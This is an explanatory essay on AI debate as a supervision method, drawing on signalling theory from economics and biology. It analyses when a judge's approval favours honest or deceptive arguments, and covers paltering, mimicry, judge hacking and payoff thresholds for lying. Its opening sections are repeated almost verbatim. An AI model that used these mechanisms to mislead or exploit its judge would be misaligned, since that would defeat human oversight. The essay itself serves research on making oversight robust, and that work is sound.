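# When selecting arguments for a judge's approval favours honest arguments and when it favours deceptive ones

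## What counts as an honest argument, and how judge approval selects arguments

AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. It belongs to a family of methods that train on approval, in which a person or another AI model scores what a system writes and training makes high-scoring output more common. Under any such method, a judge can reward only what it finds convincing, and false arguments can be convincing too. Economists and biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of signalling theory, using examples such as job applicants and peacocks. In each case, one party knows more than the other and gains when the other believes it, so it may tell the truth or imitate those who do.

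For example, a programming task might ask for the largest sum of any run of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. A candidate program tracks the best sum so far, starting from zero. It works on any list that contains a positive number, but it returns zero for a list of negative numbers, even though the correct answer for −3, −1, −2 is −1. One AI system argues that the program is correct, and another argues that it is faulty. The judge, a weaker model, cannot find the fault unaided. The system that wins the verdict gets a reward of +1, and the other gets −1.

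In signalling theory, each AI system is a sender, the party that knows more and chooses what to say. The judge, usually called the receiver in economics and philosophy, hears the arguments and decides which answer wins. A signal is anything a sender does that the judge can observe and learn from, which here is the argument. A payoff is what a player gets from the outcome, which is the reward for a sender and a correct verdict for the judge. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs, and it does not guarantee that the judge learns the truth.

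How much the judge learns from a signal depends on which senders send it. Suppose there is one sender, half of all programs are correct, and a sender with a correct program always says "I have checked this and it works". A sender with a faulty program says the same thing a fraction *q* of the time. A judge who knows all this and hears the claim should give the program a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) of being correct.

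- In a separating equilibrium senders with different knowledge send different signals. Here *q* is 0, and the judge learns the truth.
- In a pooling equilibrium all senders send the same signal. Here *q* is 1, and the judge is left at one half, where it started. In the pooling equilibria that Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), describes, the sender ignores the state of the world and the receiver ignores the signal.
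- In a hybrid equilibrium some dishonest senders imitate honest ones and the judge believes the signal only some of the time. If *q* is one half, the claim is true two times in three.

### How approval selects arguments

The simplest way to select arguments by approval is best-of-*n* selection: draw *n* arguments from a model, have the judge score them, and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't train the model, but it can greatly increase how often the judge's favourite kind of argument is selected, whether that kind is honest or deceptive. Suppose that one in a hundred of the model's arguments about the faulty program is a slick false defence that the judge scores above everything else. A single random draw produces such a defence 1% of the time, but the best of 100 draws is one 63% of the time, and the best of 500 is one 99% of the time. Selection would favour honesty just as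 strongly if the judge instead gave its top score to an equally rare argument that exhibits the failing list.

Reinforcement learning on verdicts goes further, because it changes the model. The model writes an argument, the judge rules on it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make arguments like the winning ones more probable. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by the philosophers Fallis and Lewis, illustrates the basic mechanism with an urn model borrowed from Skyrms. Each state of the world has an urn, which holds balls of a different colour for each signal the sender might send. In each round, the state of the world determines the urn, and a ball drawn at random determines the signal. Balls of that colour are then added or removed according to the payoff, so signals that bring good payoffs become more common. Truth affects this process only through the payoff,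 and the sender doesn't have to intend anything.

Which arguments get selected also depends on whether anyone opposes the sender. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer with no opponent, so selection favours whatever persuades the judge. A consultant assigned to defend the faulty program does well by listing everything the program gets right. In a debate, the other side earns its reward by producing the list −3, −1, −2, which the judge can run through the program, so selection favours arguments that still persuade the judge after an attack.

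Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, first proposed debate as a method of AI alignment in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge then has to settle only one narrow matter, rather than survey every consideration about both places.

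The proposal rests on one claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the hope is that in every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since a liar expects to lose. The proposal presents the claim as empirical and likely to depend on the setting. It also offers an analogy from complexity theory, in which a debate can settle questions far beyond what its judge could settle alone. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules do not require either of them to defend a falsehood. Many experiments instead assign one debater the wrong answer, so they test whether honesty beats lying rather than which one a debater would choose freely.

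Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. Debaters would then adapt to the models' errors as well as to those of the people whose verdicts they predict. Winning more verdicts by exploiting a judge's errors, rather than by being right, is called judge hacking.

### Four things called honesty

When people ask whether debate makes AI systems honest, they may mean any of four things: that the winning answer is true, that every statement in the argument is true, that the argument leaves out nothing decisive, or that the judge ends up with a correct belief.

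An argument can easily be honest in one of these senses but not in others. A defender of the faulty program could truthfully tell the judge that it passes all 200 tests that came with the task, runs in under a second and uses the textbook method. But none of the tests uses a list of only negative numbers, and the defender does not mention this, so the judge comes away believing that the program works. Every statement was true, but the argument was dishonest in the other three senses. Conversely, a debater may win with the right answer by citing a theorem it has made up, and the judge then rules correctly while believing in a theorem that does not exist.

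The economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines most of these distinctions precisely in *Lying and Deception in Games*. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state of the world, however the hearer interprets it. It is true if its meaning includes the true state, and it is the whole truth if it names exactly that state. A message is deceptive if it leaves the hearer's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. It is damaging if it leads the hearer to a worse decision than another message would have. Letters of recommendation that everybody inflates and everybody discounts contain lies that deceive no one, which is sometimes called puffery. Deceiving people with true statements is called paltering.

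Irving and colleagues built a game in which the liar can mislead only by paltering. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, sees only the six pixels they reveal. Players cannot misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that suggest the wrong digit. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players debated and the liar had to commit to a false label at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Without that commitment, the honest player won on 74.4%, because the liar could change which false label it argued for during the game.

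Honest selection of evidence usually beat misleading selection, but on about one image in nine, at least one lie could win using only true pixels. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy, and the authors suspect that their own rules were the cause. Players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, but proving that a digit is not an 8 requires showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The honest player could see that spot but wasn't allowed to reveal it. I think the problem here is omission more than lying, because a ban on false statements does little against a sender who selects true ones, and an opponent helps only if the rules let it supply what the sender left out.

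## What counts as an honest argument, and how judge approval selects arguments

AI debate is a proposed way of training and supervising AI systems, in which two systems argue before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards. It is one of several methods that train on approval, in which a person or another AI model scores what a system writes and training makes high-scoring output more common. In all of these methods, the judge can only reward what it finds convincing, and false arguments can be convincing too. Economists and biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of signalling theory, using examples such as job applicants and peacocks. In these cases, one party knows more than the other and gains when the other believes it, and it may either tell the truth or imitate those who do.

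Suppose a programming task asks for the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. A candidate program stores the largest sum found so far, with an initial value of zero. It works on any list that contains a positive number, but it returns zero when all the numbers are negative. For −3, −1, −2, the correct answer is −1. One AI system argues that the program is correct, and another argues that it is faulty. The judge, a weaker model, cannot find the fault unaided. The system the judge sides with gets a reward of +1, and the other gets −1.

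In signalling theory, each AI system is a sender, the party that knows more and chooses what to say. The judge, usually called the receiver, hears the arguments and decides which answer wins. A signal is anything a sender does that the judge can observe and learn from, which here is the argument. A payoff is what a player gets from the outcome. A sender's payoff is its reward, and the judge's is a correct verdict. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so there can be an equilibrium in which the judge doesn't learn the truth.

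How much the judge learns from a signal depends on how often it accompanies correct and faulty programs. Suppose there is one sender and half of all programs are correct. The sender says "I have checked this and it works" whenever the program is correct, and a fraction *q* of the time when it is faulty. A judge who knows this and hears the claim should assign a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) to the program being correct.

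- In a separating equilibrium senders with different knowledge send different signals. Here *q* is 0, and the judge learns the truth.
- In a pooling equilibrium all senders send the same signal. Here *q* is 1, and the judge stays at one half, where it started. In the pooling equilibria that Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), describes, the sender ignores the state of the world and the receiver ignores the signal.
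- In a hybrid equilibrium some dishonest senders imitate honest ones and the judge believes the signal only some of the time. If *q* is one half, the claim is true two times in three.

### How approval selects arguments

The simplest way to select arguments by approval is best-of-*n* selection: a model generates *n* arguments, the judge scores them, and the one with the highest score is kept. This can have a large effect without any training of the model. Suppose that one in a hundred of the arguments a model writes about the faulty program is a slick false defence that the judge scores above everything else. A single draw is such a defence 1% of the time, but the best of 100 draws is one 63% of the time, and the best of 500 is one 99% of the time. The same arithmetic favours honesty if the judge gives its top score to a rare argument that exhibits the failing list, because best-of-*n* selection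 favours whatever the judge scores highest, whether true or false.

Reinforcement learning on verdicts goes further, because it changes the model. The model writes an argument, the judge rules, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that arguments like the winning ones become more probable. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, the philosophers Fallis and Lewis borrow a simple model of this mechanism from Skyrms. Each state of the world has an urn of coloured balls, with a colour for each signal the sender might send. In each round, nature picks the urn, a random draw picks the ball, and the payoff determines how many balls of that colour are added or removed. Colours with higher payoffs become more common. Whether a signal is true matters only if it affects the payoff, and the sender doesn't have to intend anything.

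Whether anyone opposes the sender also matters. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer unopposed, so a consultant assigned to defend the faulty program does well by listing everything the program gets right. In a debate, an argument that wins has at least survived an opponent's attack. Here the opponent is rewarded for producing the list −3, −1, −2, which the judge can run through the program to see it fail.

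*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a method of AI alignment. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider everything about both places, because the exchange continues until one agent no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and by then only one narrow matter is left to settle.

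"AI safety via debate" rests on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the hope is that in every equilibrium both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper treats the claim as empirical and likely to depend on the setting, though it also offers an analogy from complexity theory in which debate settles questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules do not reward either agent for defending a falsehood. The paper's experiments drop this feature and assign one player to lie, so they test whether honesty beats lying but not whether a debater free to choose its answer would learn to be honest or to lie.

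Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. Debaters would then adapt to the model's errors as well as to those of the people whose verdicts it predicts. This is called judge hacking, which means winning more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

### Four things called honesty

People who ask whether debate makes AI systems honest may be asking whether the winning answer is true, whether each statement in the argument is true, whether the argument leaves out anything decisive, or whether the judge ends up with a correct belief.

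An argument can be honest in one of these senses but not in others. A defender of the faulty program could truthfully tell the judge that it passes all 200 tests that came with the task, runs in under a second and uses the textbook method, without mentioning that none of the tests uses a list of only negative numbers. If the judge concludes that the program works, the argument is honest only in the sense that its statements are true. A debater may also win with the right answer by citing a theorem it has made up, in which case the judge rules correctly but wrongly believes that the theorem exists.

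In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines most of these distinctions precisely. A message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state of the world, however the hearer interprets it. It is true if its meaning includes the true state, and it is the whole truth if it names exactly that state. Deception depends on the hearer. A message deceives if it leaves the hearer's beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Damage is separate from deception, and occurs when the message leads the hearer to a worse decision than another message would have. Letters of recommendation that everybody inflates and everybody discounts contain lies that deceive no one, which Sobel calls puffery. Using true statements to deceive is called paltering.

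Irving and colleagues built a game in which the liar misleads mainly by paltering. Two players see an image of a handwritten digit. The judge, a small neural network, sees only the six pixels that the players reveal. A player cannot misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that suggest the wrong digit. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players debated and the liar had to commit to a false label at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Without that commitment, the honest player won on 74.4%, because the liar could change its claim during the game.

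Honest selection of evidence usually beat misleading selection, but on about one image in nine a lie won even though every pixel shown was genuine. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, and the paper suggests that the game's rules may be the reason. Players could reveal only pixels with ink in them, but proving that a digit is not an 8 means showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. The honest player could see that blank spot but was not allowed to reveal it. A ban on false statements does little against a sender who misleads by selecting true ones, and an opponent helps only if the rules let it supply the evidence the sender left out.

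### When a signal is deceptive

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. This definition excludes deception by fireflies and butterflies, and applying it to AI arguments would require a theory of AI intentions. Skyrms's alternative, which Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise, uses only probabilities and payoffs. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

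Fallis and Lewis accept the outline of Skyrms's account but reject its details. Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups and you turn over the third, which is empty. Your probabilities move from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One of the false possibilities has become more probable, so by Skyrms's test the empty cup has misled you, although you have plainly learned something. They propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall.

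They also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit, which is supposed to show that the misleading is no accident. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have got from a receiver who knew the truth. In one of their games, a sender gets 4 by misleading and would get 0 from an informed receiver, so the signal meets Skyrms's test for benefit. But an uninformative signal would have got the sender 12, and the misleading signal becomes rarer under selection. They argue that the benefit should explain why the signal persists. They also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer, because it doesn't help explain the signal and it rules out white lies.

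A harder case is the female *Photuris* firefly, which copies the mating flash of *Photinus* females, lures the males and eats them. This is mimicry, which means sending an honest sender's signal without the quality or truth it indicates. But once a population reaches equilibrium, the flash raises the probability of a mate and of a predator in the same proportion. Fallis and Lewis concluded that the flash then no longer misleads and so does not deceive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* compares that conclusion with an executive's question about whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

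Fallis and Lewis later revised their view in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, which gives a new account of what signals mean, under which the male is misled. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, get the same result by taking a signal's meaning from the contexts in which sender and receiver have common interests. "Wolf" then means wolf however often the boy lies, and the flash means a receptive *Photinus* female, so the predator's flash is false. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, define deception as a form of copying, in which a trait has the function of producing the state of mind that the real thing would produce, but with false content.

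Martínez raises a different objection in *Deception as cooperation*. He grants that defining deception as misleading signals that benefit the sender captures much of what people mean by the word, then constructs a code midway between the sender's best outcome and the receiver's best. One of its signals, sent in the second of three equally likely states, lowers the probability of that state from 0.33 to 0.3 and gets the sender a better result. The signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's, even though a fair-minded designer might have chosen the code. That is a good reason to assess a debate by how well the judge does over many questions rather than by single arguments. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), Martínez also presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without undermining the transfer of information.

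From here on, a signal is deceptive if it benefits the sender by giving the judge a false belief, even if each statement in it is true. An argument that moves the judge towards the wrong answer counts, even if it doesn't fully convince the judge. The benefit must be the kind that keeps the signal in use, so an honest slip does not count, but the judge need not be harmed. Silence that only leaves the judge ignorant is an omission rather than a deception, which makes this definition narrower than Sobel's. Mimicry counts whenever the judge mistakes the copy for the real thing, even if the judge knows that copies exist. A signal is honest if it reliably accompanies the state of the world that the judge takes it to indicate.

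Debates between two answers avoid some of these puzzles, because anything that lowers the probability of the true answer raises that of the only false one. In the hybrid case above, the claim "it works" about a faulty program raises the judge's probability that it works from one half to two thirds, which is misleading by Skyrms's test, Fallis and Lewis's, and Sobel's. In the pooling case, the judge's belief does not change. Sobel points out that nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores the message, so an absence of deception may mean only that the judge is ignoring the arguments.

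### Cost, judge and verification

Whether approval favours honest arguments depends on three conditions, and the evidence needs reading against each of them.

Cost structure covers how much a false argument burdens its sender compared with a true one. Signalling theorists speak of differential cost when a false signal burdens its sender more, or benefits them less, than a true one. In a debate, cost structure also covers the refutation cost, which is the effort an honest opponent needs to show the judge that a false argument is false. The opponent can refute the faulty program with a list of three numbers. For an argument of a thousand steps with one bad step somewhere, refutation could take more effort than either debater can manage.

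Judge capability is the judge's ability to follow an argument and weigh it without prejudice. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They expect that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. Majority votes among several judges, or practice at judging, might help judges who are below it.

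Verification means being able to check a claim against something the sender does not control. Messages range from cheap talk, which senders can use without penalty and nobody can check, to verifiable evidence, which a sender can withhold but cannot forge, like the pixels in the digit game. In the limiting case given by Irving and colleagues, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, however able the judge is. But even a weak judge can settle the dispute over the program if the judge can run the program on −3, −1, −2.

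## Signalling models in which lying costs more than telling the truth

An employer cannot see how productive a job applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, found that applicants' choices about education can reveal which of them are productive if education costs productive people less than it costs others.

### Spence's condition

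In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and others produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least *t* of education are the more productive ones, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Each worker then gets either *t* or no education, because any other amount adds costs without raising pay.

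A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *t* with it, so they are better off without it if *t* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − *t*/2 with it, so they are better off with it if *t* is below 2. Any threshold *t* between 1 and 2 therefore gives a separating equilibrium, in which the employer's belief is correct. At *t* = 1.5, a more productive worker nets 1.25 with education, while a less productive worker would net 0.5.

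The same reasoning applies to any signal. Suppose being believed by the judge is worth *B* to a sender, and the signal costs an honest sender *c*₁ and a dishonest one *c*₂. The signal separates them when *c*₁ < *B* < *c*₂. If being believed is worth *B*₁ to honest senders and *B*₂ to dishonest ones, the condition becomes *B*₁ − *c*₁ > 0 > *B*₂ − *c*₂. This is the differential-cost condition, and it does not require *c*₁ to be large, or even positive. In Spence's model, *c*₁ is positive because education costs productive workers half of what it costs the others, so any threshold that deters imitators costs productive workers at least 0.5.

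If the signal costs everyone the same, no value of *B* fits between the two costs, and Spence shows that the employer can then never learn anything useful from education. People may still get it. Suppose half the workers are productive, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone who has reached the threshold and 1 to anyone who hasn't. If reaching the threshold costs less than 0.5, everybody does it. The requirement is useless but can last indefinitely, because nobody skips the education and so the employer never sees that it makes no difference. A judge who expects every debater to sound confident and cite sources could end up in the same position.

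Unequal costs are necessary for separation but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of 1 or 3 units, one unit would not keep imitators out, and three would cost a productive worker 1.5 to gain 1. The cost also has to vary with the quality the signal is meant to reveal. Spence notes that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may vary with one ability and not another. Well-organised prose might be hard for a weak AI model to write and easy for a strong one. A judge could then use it to identify the stronger debater, but it would not help the judge identify the true answer if the strong model writes equally well for either side.

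Separation can also leave all workers worse off than they would be without the signal. If half the workers are more productive and nobody signals, everyone earns the average wage of 1.5. In the separating equilibrium, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive ones net less than 1.5 after the cost of the signal.

### Handicaps, and why honest senders need not pay

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar explanation for ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Darwin had argued that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them, but he did not explain where the preference came from. Zahavi answered that the tail endangers the male carrying it, so a male that survives with a large one has passed a test. He called such traits handicaps, and later argued that every reliable signal has to be costly, and even wasteful.

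*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how this idea went from controversy to the textbooks. The turning point came in 1990, when Alan Grafen proved in two papers that an honest equilibrium can exist when ornaments have a higher marginal cost for low-quality males, and concluded that Zahavi had been right.

In his model, a male's payoff is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival. His mating success equals the female's estimate of his quality raised to the power 0.3. Each unit of ornament multiplies his chance of survival by his true quality, a number between 0.2 and 0.8. In the equilibrium where the worst male grows no ornament, the best male grows about 0.59 units and keeps 88% of his chance of survival. The worst male would keep only 39% with the same ornament. The ornament raises the best male's payoff from 0.62 to 0.82, but copying it would reduce the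 worst male's from 0.62 to 0.36.

Penn and Számadó object that this proof supports a different idea, which Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their ornaments to what their condition can bear. Grafen's males waste nothing. They signal despite the cost, and females can rely on the ornament because the cost differs between males. Part of the disagreement is over what "handicap" means, but the difference between the two ideas matters for a judge. On Zahavi's original view, a judge should trust arguments that cost their senders a lot, whereas on Grafen's model a high cost is a reason for trust only if the cost would be higher for a liar.

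Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals need not be costly if the cost of lying is high enough to deter it. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and incurs no cost.

The cost need not be this drastic. A sender who exaggerates slightly gains a little, so honesty requires the cost to rise at least as fast as the gain as the signal passes the truth. The cost can stay close to zero up to the truth and then climb steeply. Lachmann and colleagues constructed a smooth cost of this kind for Grafen's model, in which honest males incur a cost of less than 0.01. Males in Grafen's original version incurred higher costs because he assumed a particular formula for the cost of an ornament.

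Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the result. Let *B*(*z*) be a sender's benefit from receiving an amount *z* of some resource, and let *ẑ* be the amount the receiver would choose to give if it knew the sender's quality. Signalling adds a term *T* to the benefit, and the sender is honest if *B* + *T* peaks at *ẑ*. Any such term has the form

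*T* = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

where *ε* is positive. The second term cancels the sender's gain from asking for slightly more, and the third makes the honest request a peak rather than a trough. *D* is what signalling adds to or takes from an honest sender's payoff. It drops out when one looks for the peak, so it has no effect on honesty and can take any value. An honest signal can even benefit the sender apart from the receiver's response. These conditions describe the neighbourhood of the honest request, so they rule out small exaggerations, and one still has to check that a large lie doesn't pay.

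Lachmann and colleagues also predict cheap signals where signallers' and receivers' interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. In their idealised comparison, a peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before she mates, so the signal's cost has to come from growing the tail. A sparrow's black bib advertises fighting ability and costs almost nothing to grow, but a rival can test the claim by starting a fight, and sparrows attack bluffers.

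Debate is meant to be closer to the sparrows' case. An honest debater should be able to state a true answer with little penalty, while a dishonest one should be penalised when the opponent exposes the lie.

### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The standard biological model of costly honesty is John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes it as a game between a parent with food and a child who may be needy or healthy. The parent cannot see which. With the food, the child has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy child has a fitness of 1 − *a* and a healthy one 1 − *b*, where *a* is larger than *b*. Begging lowers the child's fitness by *c*, and giving up the food lowers the parent's by *d*. Because they are related, each adds a fraction *r* of the other's fitness to its own.

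The parent wants to feed a needy child but not a healthy one if *ra* > *d* > *rb*. A child who gets the food gains *a* or *b*, but loses *c* by begging and *rd* through the parent's loss. Honest begging is therefore an equilibrium when

*a* ≥ *c* + *rd* ≥ *b*.

With *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4, *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the parent would feed only a needy child, and begging is honest if it costs between 0.25 and 0.65. Below 0.25 healthy children beg too, and above 0.65 even needy children do not beg.

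Begging costs both kinds of child the same here, so it can separate them only because the needy child benefits more. A cost high enough to deter a healthy child also falls on the needy one. Kane and Zollman note that in some versions of the game, both parties would do better with no communication at all.

The conflict of interest matters as much as the cost. If the food were worth only 0.1 to a healthy child, the child would not want to take it from the parent, and begging could be honest without being costly. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he noticed this only when he worked through the model. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that cost-free signals can be honest under much more general conditions. The child's message is then coarse, with one signal covering several degrees of need.

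Later work also undermined the prediction that begging must have one particular cost. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) showed that the prediction holds only if the cost of a signal doesn't depend on the child's condition. If the cost does depend on it, many cost functions can keep begging honest.

### When a lie pays in a debate

In a debate, an opponent may expose the lie. Suppose that winning pays 1, conceding pays 0 and inventing a lie costs *k*. With probability *q* the opponent exposes the lie, which costs the liar *K*. Otherwise the lie wins. The expected payoff from lying is

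(1 − *q*) − *qK* − *k*,

and lying beats conceding when this is above 0, or when *q* is below (1 − *k*)/(1 + *K*). With *k* = 0.1 and *K* = 1, lying stops paying once the opponent exposes 45% of lies. Raising *K* to 3 brings that down to 22.5%. If both costs are zero, lying pays whenever there is any chance that the lie will survive.

The last case usually applies when an experimenter assigns a debater the false side. The loser typically gets the same reward whether it concedes at once or defends a lie until the opponent exposes it. *K*, which measures how much worse exposure is than conceding, is therefore zero, and the debater risks nothing by lying, even if its lies almost always fail.

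If the rules also forbid conceding, everything the debater can say defends the false answer, so a larger penalty *K* only changes which defence it prefers. With *K* = 3 and no cost of invention, a lie that wins 60% of the time and is exposed 40% of the time has an expected payoff of −0.6. Paltering, or selecting true but misleading facts, has an expected payoff of 0.5 if it wins 50% of the time and otherwise loses without penalty. The penalty therefore moves the debater from lying to paltering, and the judge still reaches the wrong verdict half the time.

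A debater who may choose sides can do better than concede by arguing for the true answer. Suppose this wins 80% of the time, with a payoff of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and no deduction for making the argument. The debater then compares the payoff from lying with 0.8, instead of with the 0 from conceding.

| Cost of inventing a lie (*k*) | Cost of exposure (*K*) | Lying beats conceding if *q* is below | Lying beats arguing for the truth if *q* is below |
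|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

The choice of sides matters more here than the penalty. Even without costs, an opponent who exposes a fifth of lies is enough to make honesty the better strategy, because a liar gives up a side that usually wins. This depends on the judge accepting the truth. If the true side won only 30% of the time, perhaps because the judge found the true answer implausible, then without costs lying would be the better strategy unless the opponent exposed at least 70% of lies.

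To predict which side a debater would choose, we therefore need to know how often debaters win when arguing for the truth as well as when arguing for a lie.

### When mimicry is cheap

If mimicry costs less than it gains, full separation is impossible, but the signal may still carry some information. Suppose that in the Sidney game above, begging costs only 0.1 and a quarter of children are needy. If only needy children begged, the parent would feed every beggar, so healthy children would start to beg. If all children begged, too few beggars would be needy for the parent to feed any of them, so begging would bring no benefit. Kane and Zollman compare this cycle to matching pennies, a game in which each player wants to change its move once it knows the other's.

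The cycle has one resting point, a hybrid equilibrium in which, with these numbers, all needy children beg, a third of healthy ones do, and the parent feeds 40% of beggars. Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman described this equilibrium in the Sidney game, following work by Elliott Wagner. In 2013, Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Huttegger showed that hybrid equilibria also occur in several other signalling games where interests partly conflict.

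The same thing can happen with a judge of arguments. Suppose 40% of senders have a true claim, and every sender gains 1 if the judge accepts its claim. The judge gains 2 by accepting a true claim and loses 3 by accepting a false one, so it accepts a claim only if it is at least 60% confident that the claim is true. Truthful senders back their claims with a detailed argument, which a liar can imitate by giving up 0.3 of its payoff.

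If a fraction *m* of liars imitate the argument, the judge's confidence on seeing it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*m*). Below 60%, the judge would reject every such argument and liars would stop mimicking. Above 60%, the judge would accept every one and all the liars would mimic. The equilibrium is therefore at exactly 60%, which gives *m* = 4/9. A liar must also be indifferent between mimicking and staying silent, so the judge accepts the argument 30% of the time, just enough to offset the 0.3 a liar loses by mimicking. The judge accepts truthful senders' arguments at the same rate, so they take part only if they can make the argument for less than 0.3.

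The argument raises the judge's confidence from 40% to 60%, but at 60% the judge expects to gain nothing by accepting, so it would do just as well by rejecting everyone. Truthful senders also do badly, because the judge rejects 70% of them.

If the cost of mimicry rises to 0.6, liars still mimic 4/9 of the time, because the judge's threshold sets that fraction. However, the judge accepts 60% of the arguments instead of 30%, so truthful senders are believed twice as often. At the original cost, a stricter judge who requires 80% confidence reduces mimicry to one liar in six but still accepts only 30% of the arguments. Mimicry stops altogether when its cost exceeds the value of being believed.

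Suppose instead that 70% of senders are truthful. Even if every liar mimics them, the judge is 70% confident and accepts. Being accepted is worth 1 and mimicry costs 0.3, so every liar mimics. The judge accepts everyone, including the 30% who are lying, and learns nothing from the argument because everyone sends it, as with Spence's useless job requirement. A judge who mostly hears from honest senders can be easier to exploit than one who has reason to be suspicious.

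### Free talk, inflated claims and skill at gaming

When lying costs nothing, how much a sender can communicate depends on how closely its interests match the judge's. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, under standard assumptions, the sender in equilibrium reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) published a corrigendum correcting mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist.

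Suppose an AI system knows how reliable a program is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The judge wants its trust in the program to equal the program's reliability, while the system wants that trust to be 0.1 higher. The judge can't rely on exact reports, because the system would gain by exaggerating slightly. But the system can still truthfully report whether the reliability is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The judge responds with a trust of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each interval. If the reliability is exactly 0.3, the system wants a trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It therefore prefers to send "low" when the reliability is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the system wanted trust to be 0.25 higher than the reliability, the judge could learn nothing from its messages.

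A debater rewarded only for winning wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Any statement that takes no effort, risks no penalty and makes the judge more likely to accept a true claim would work equally well for a false one, so liars would use it too. Cheap talk from a single such debater therefore cannot help the judge on its own.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies cases where lying is possible but costly. The sender bears a cost that rises at an increasing rate as the claim moves further from the truth. This cost could come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. In the model, nearly all senders exaggerate.

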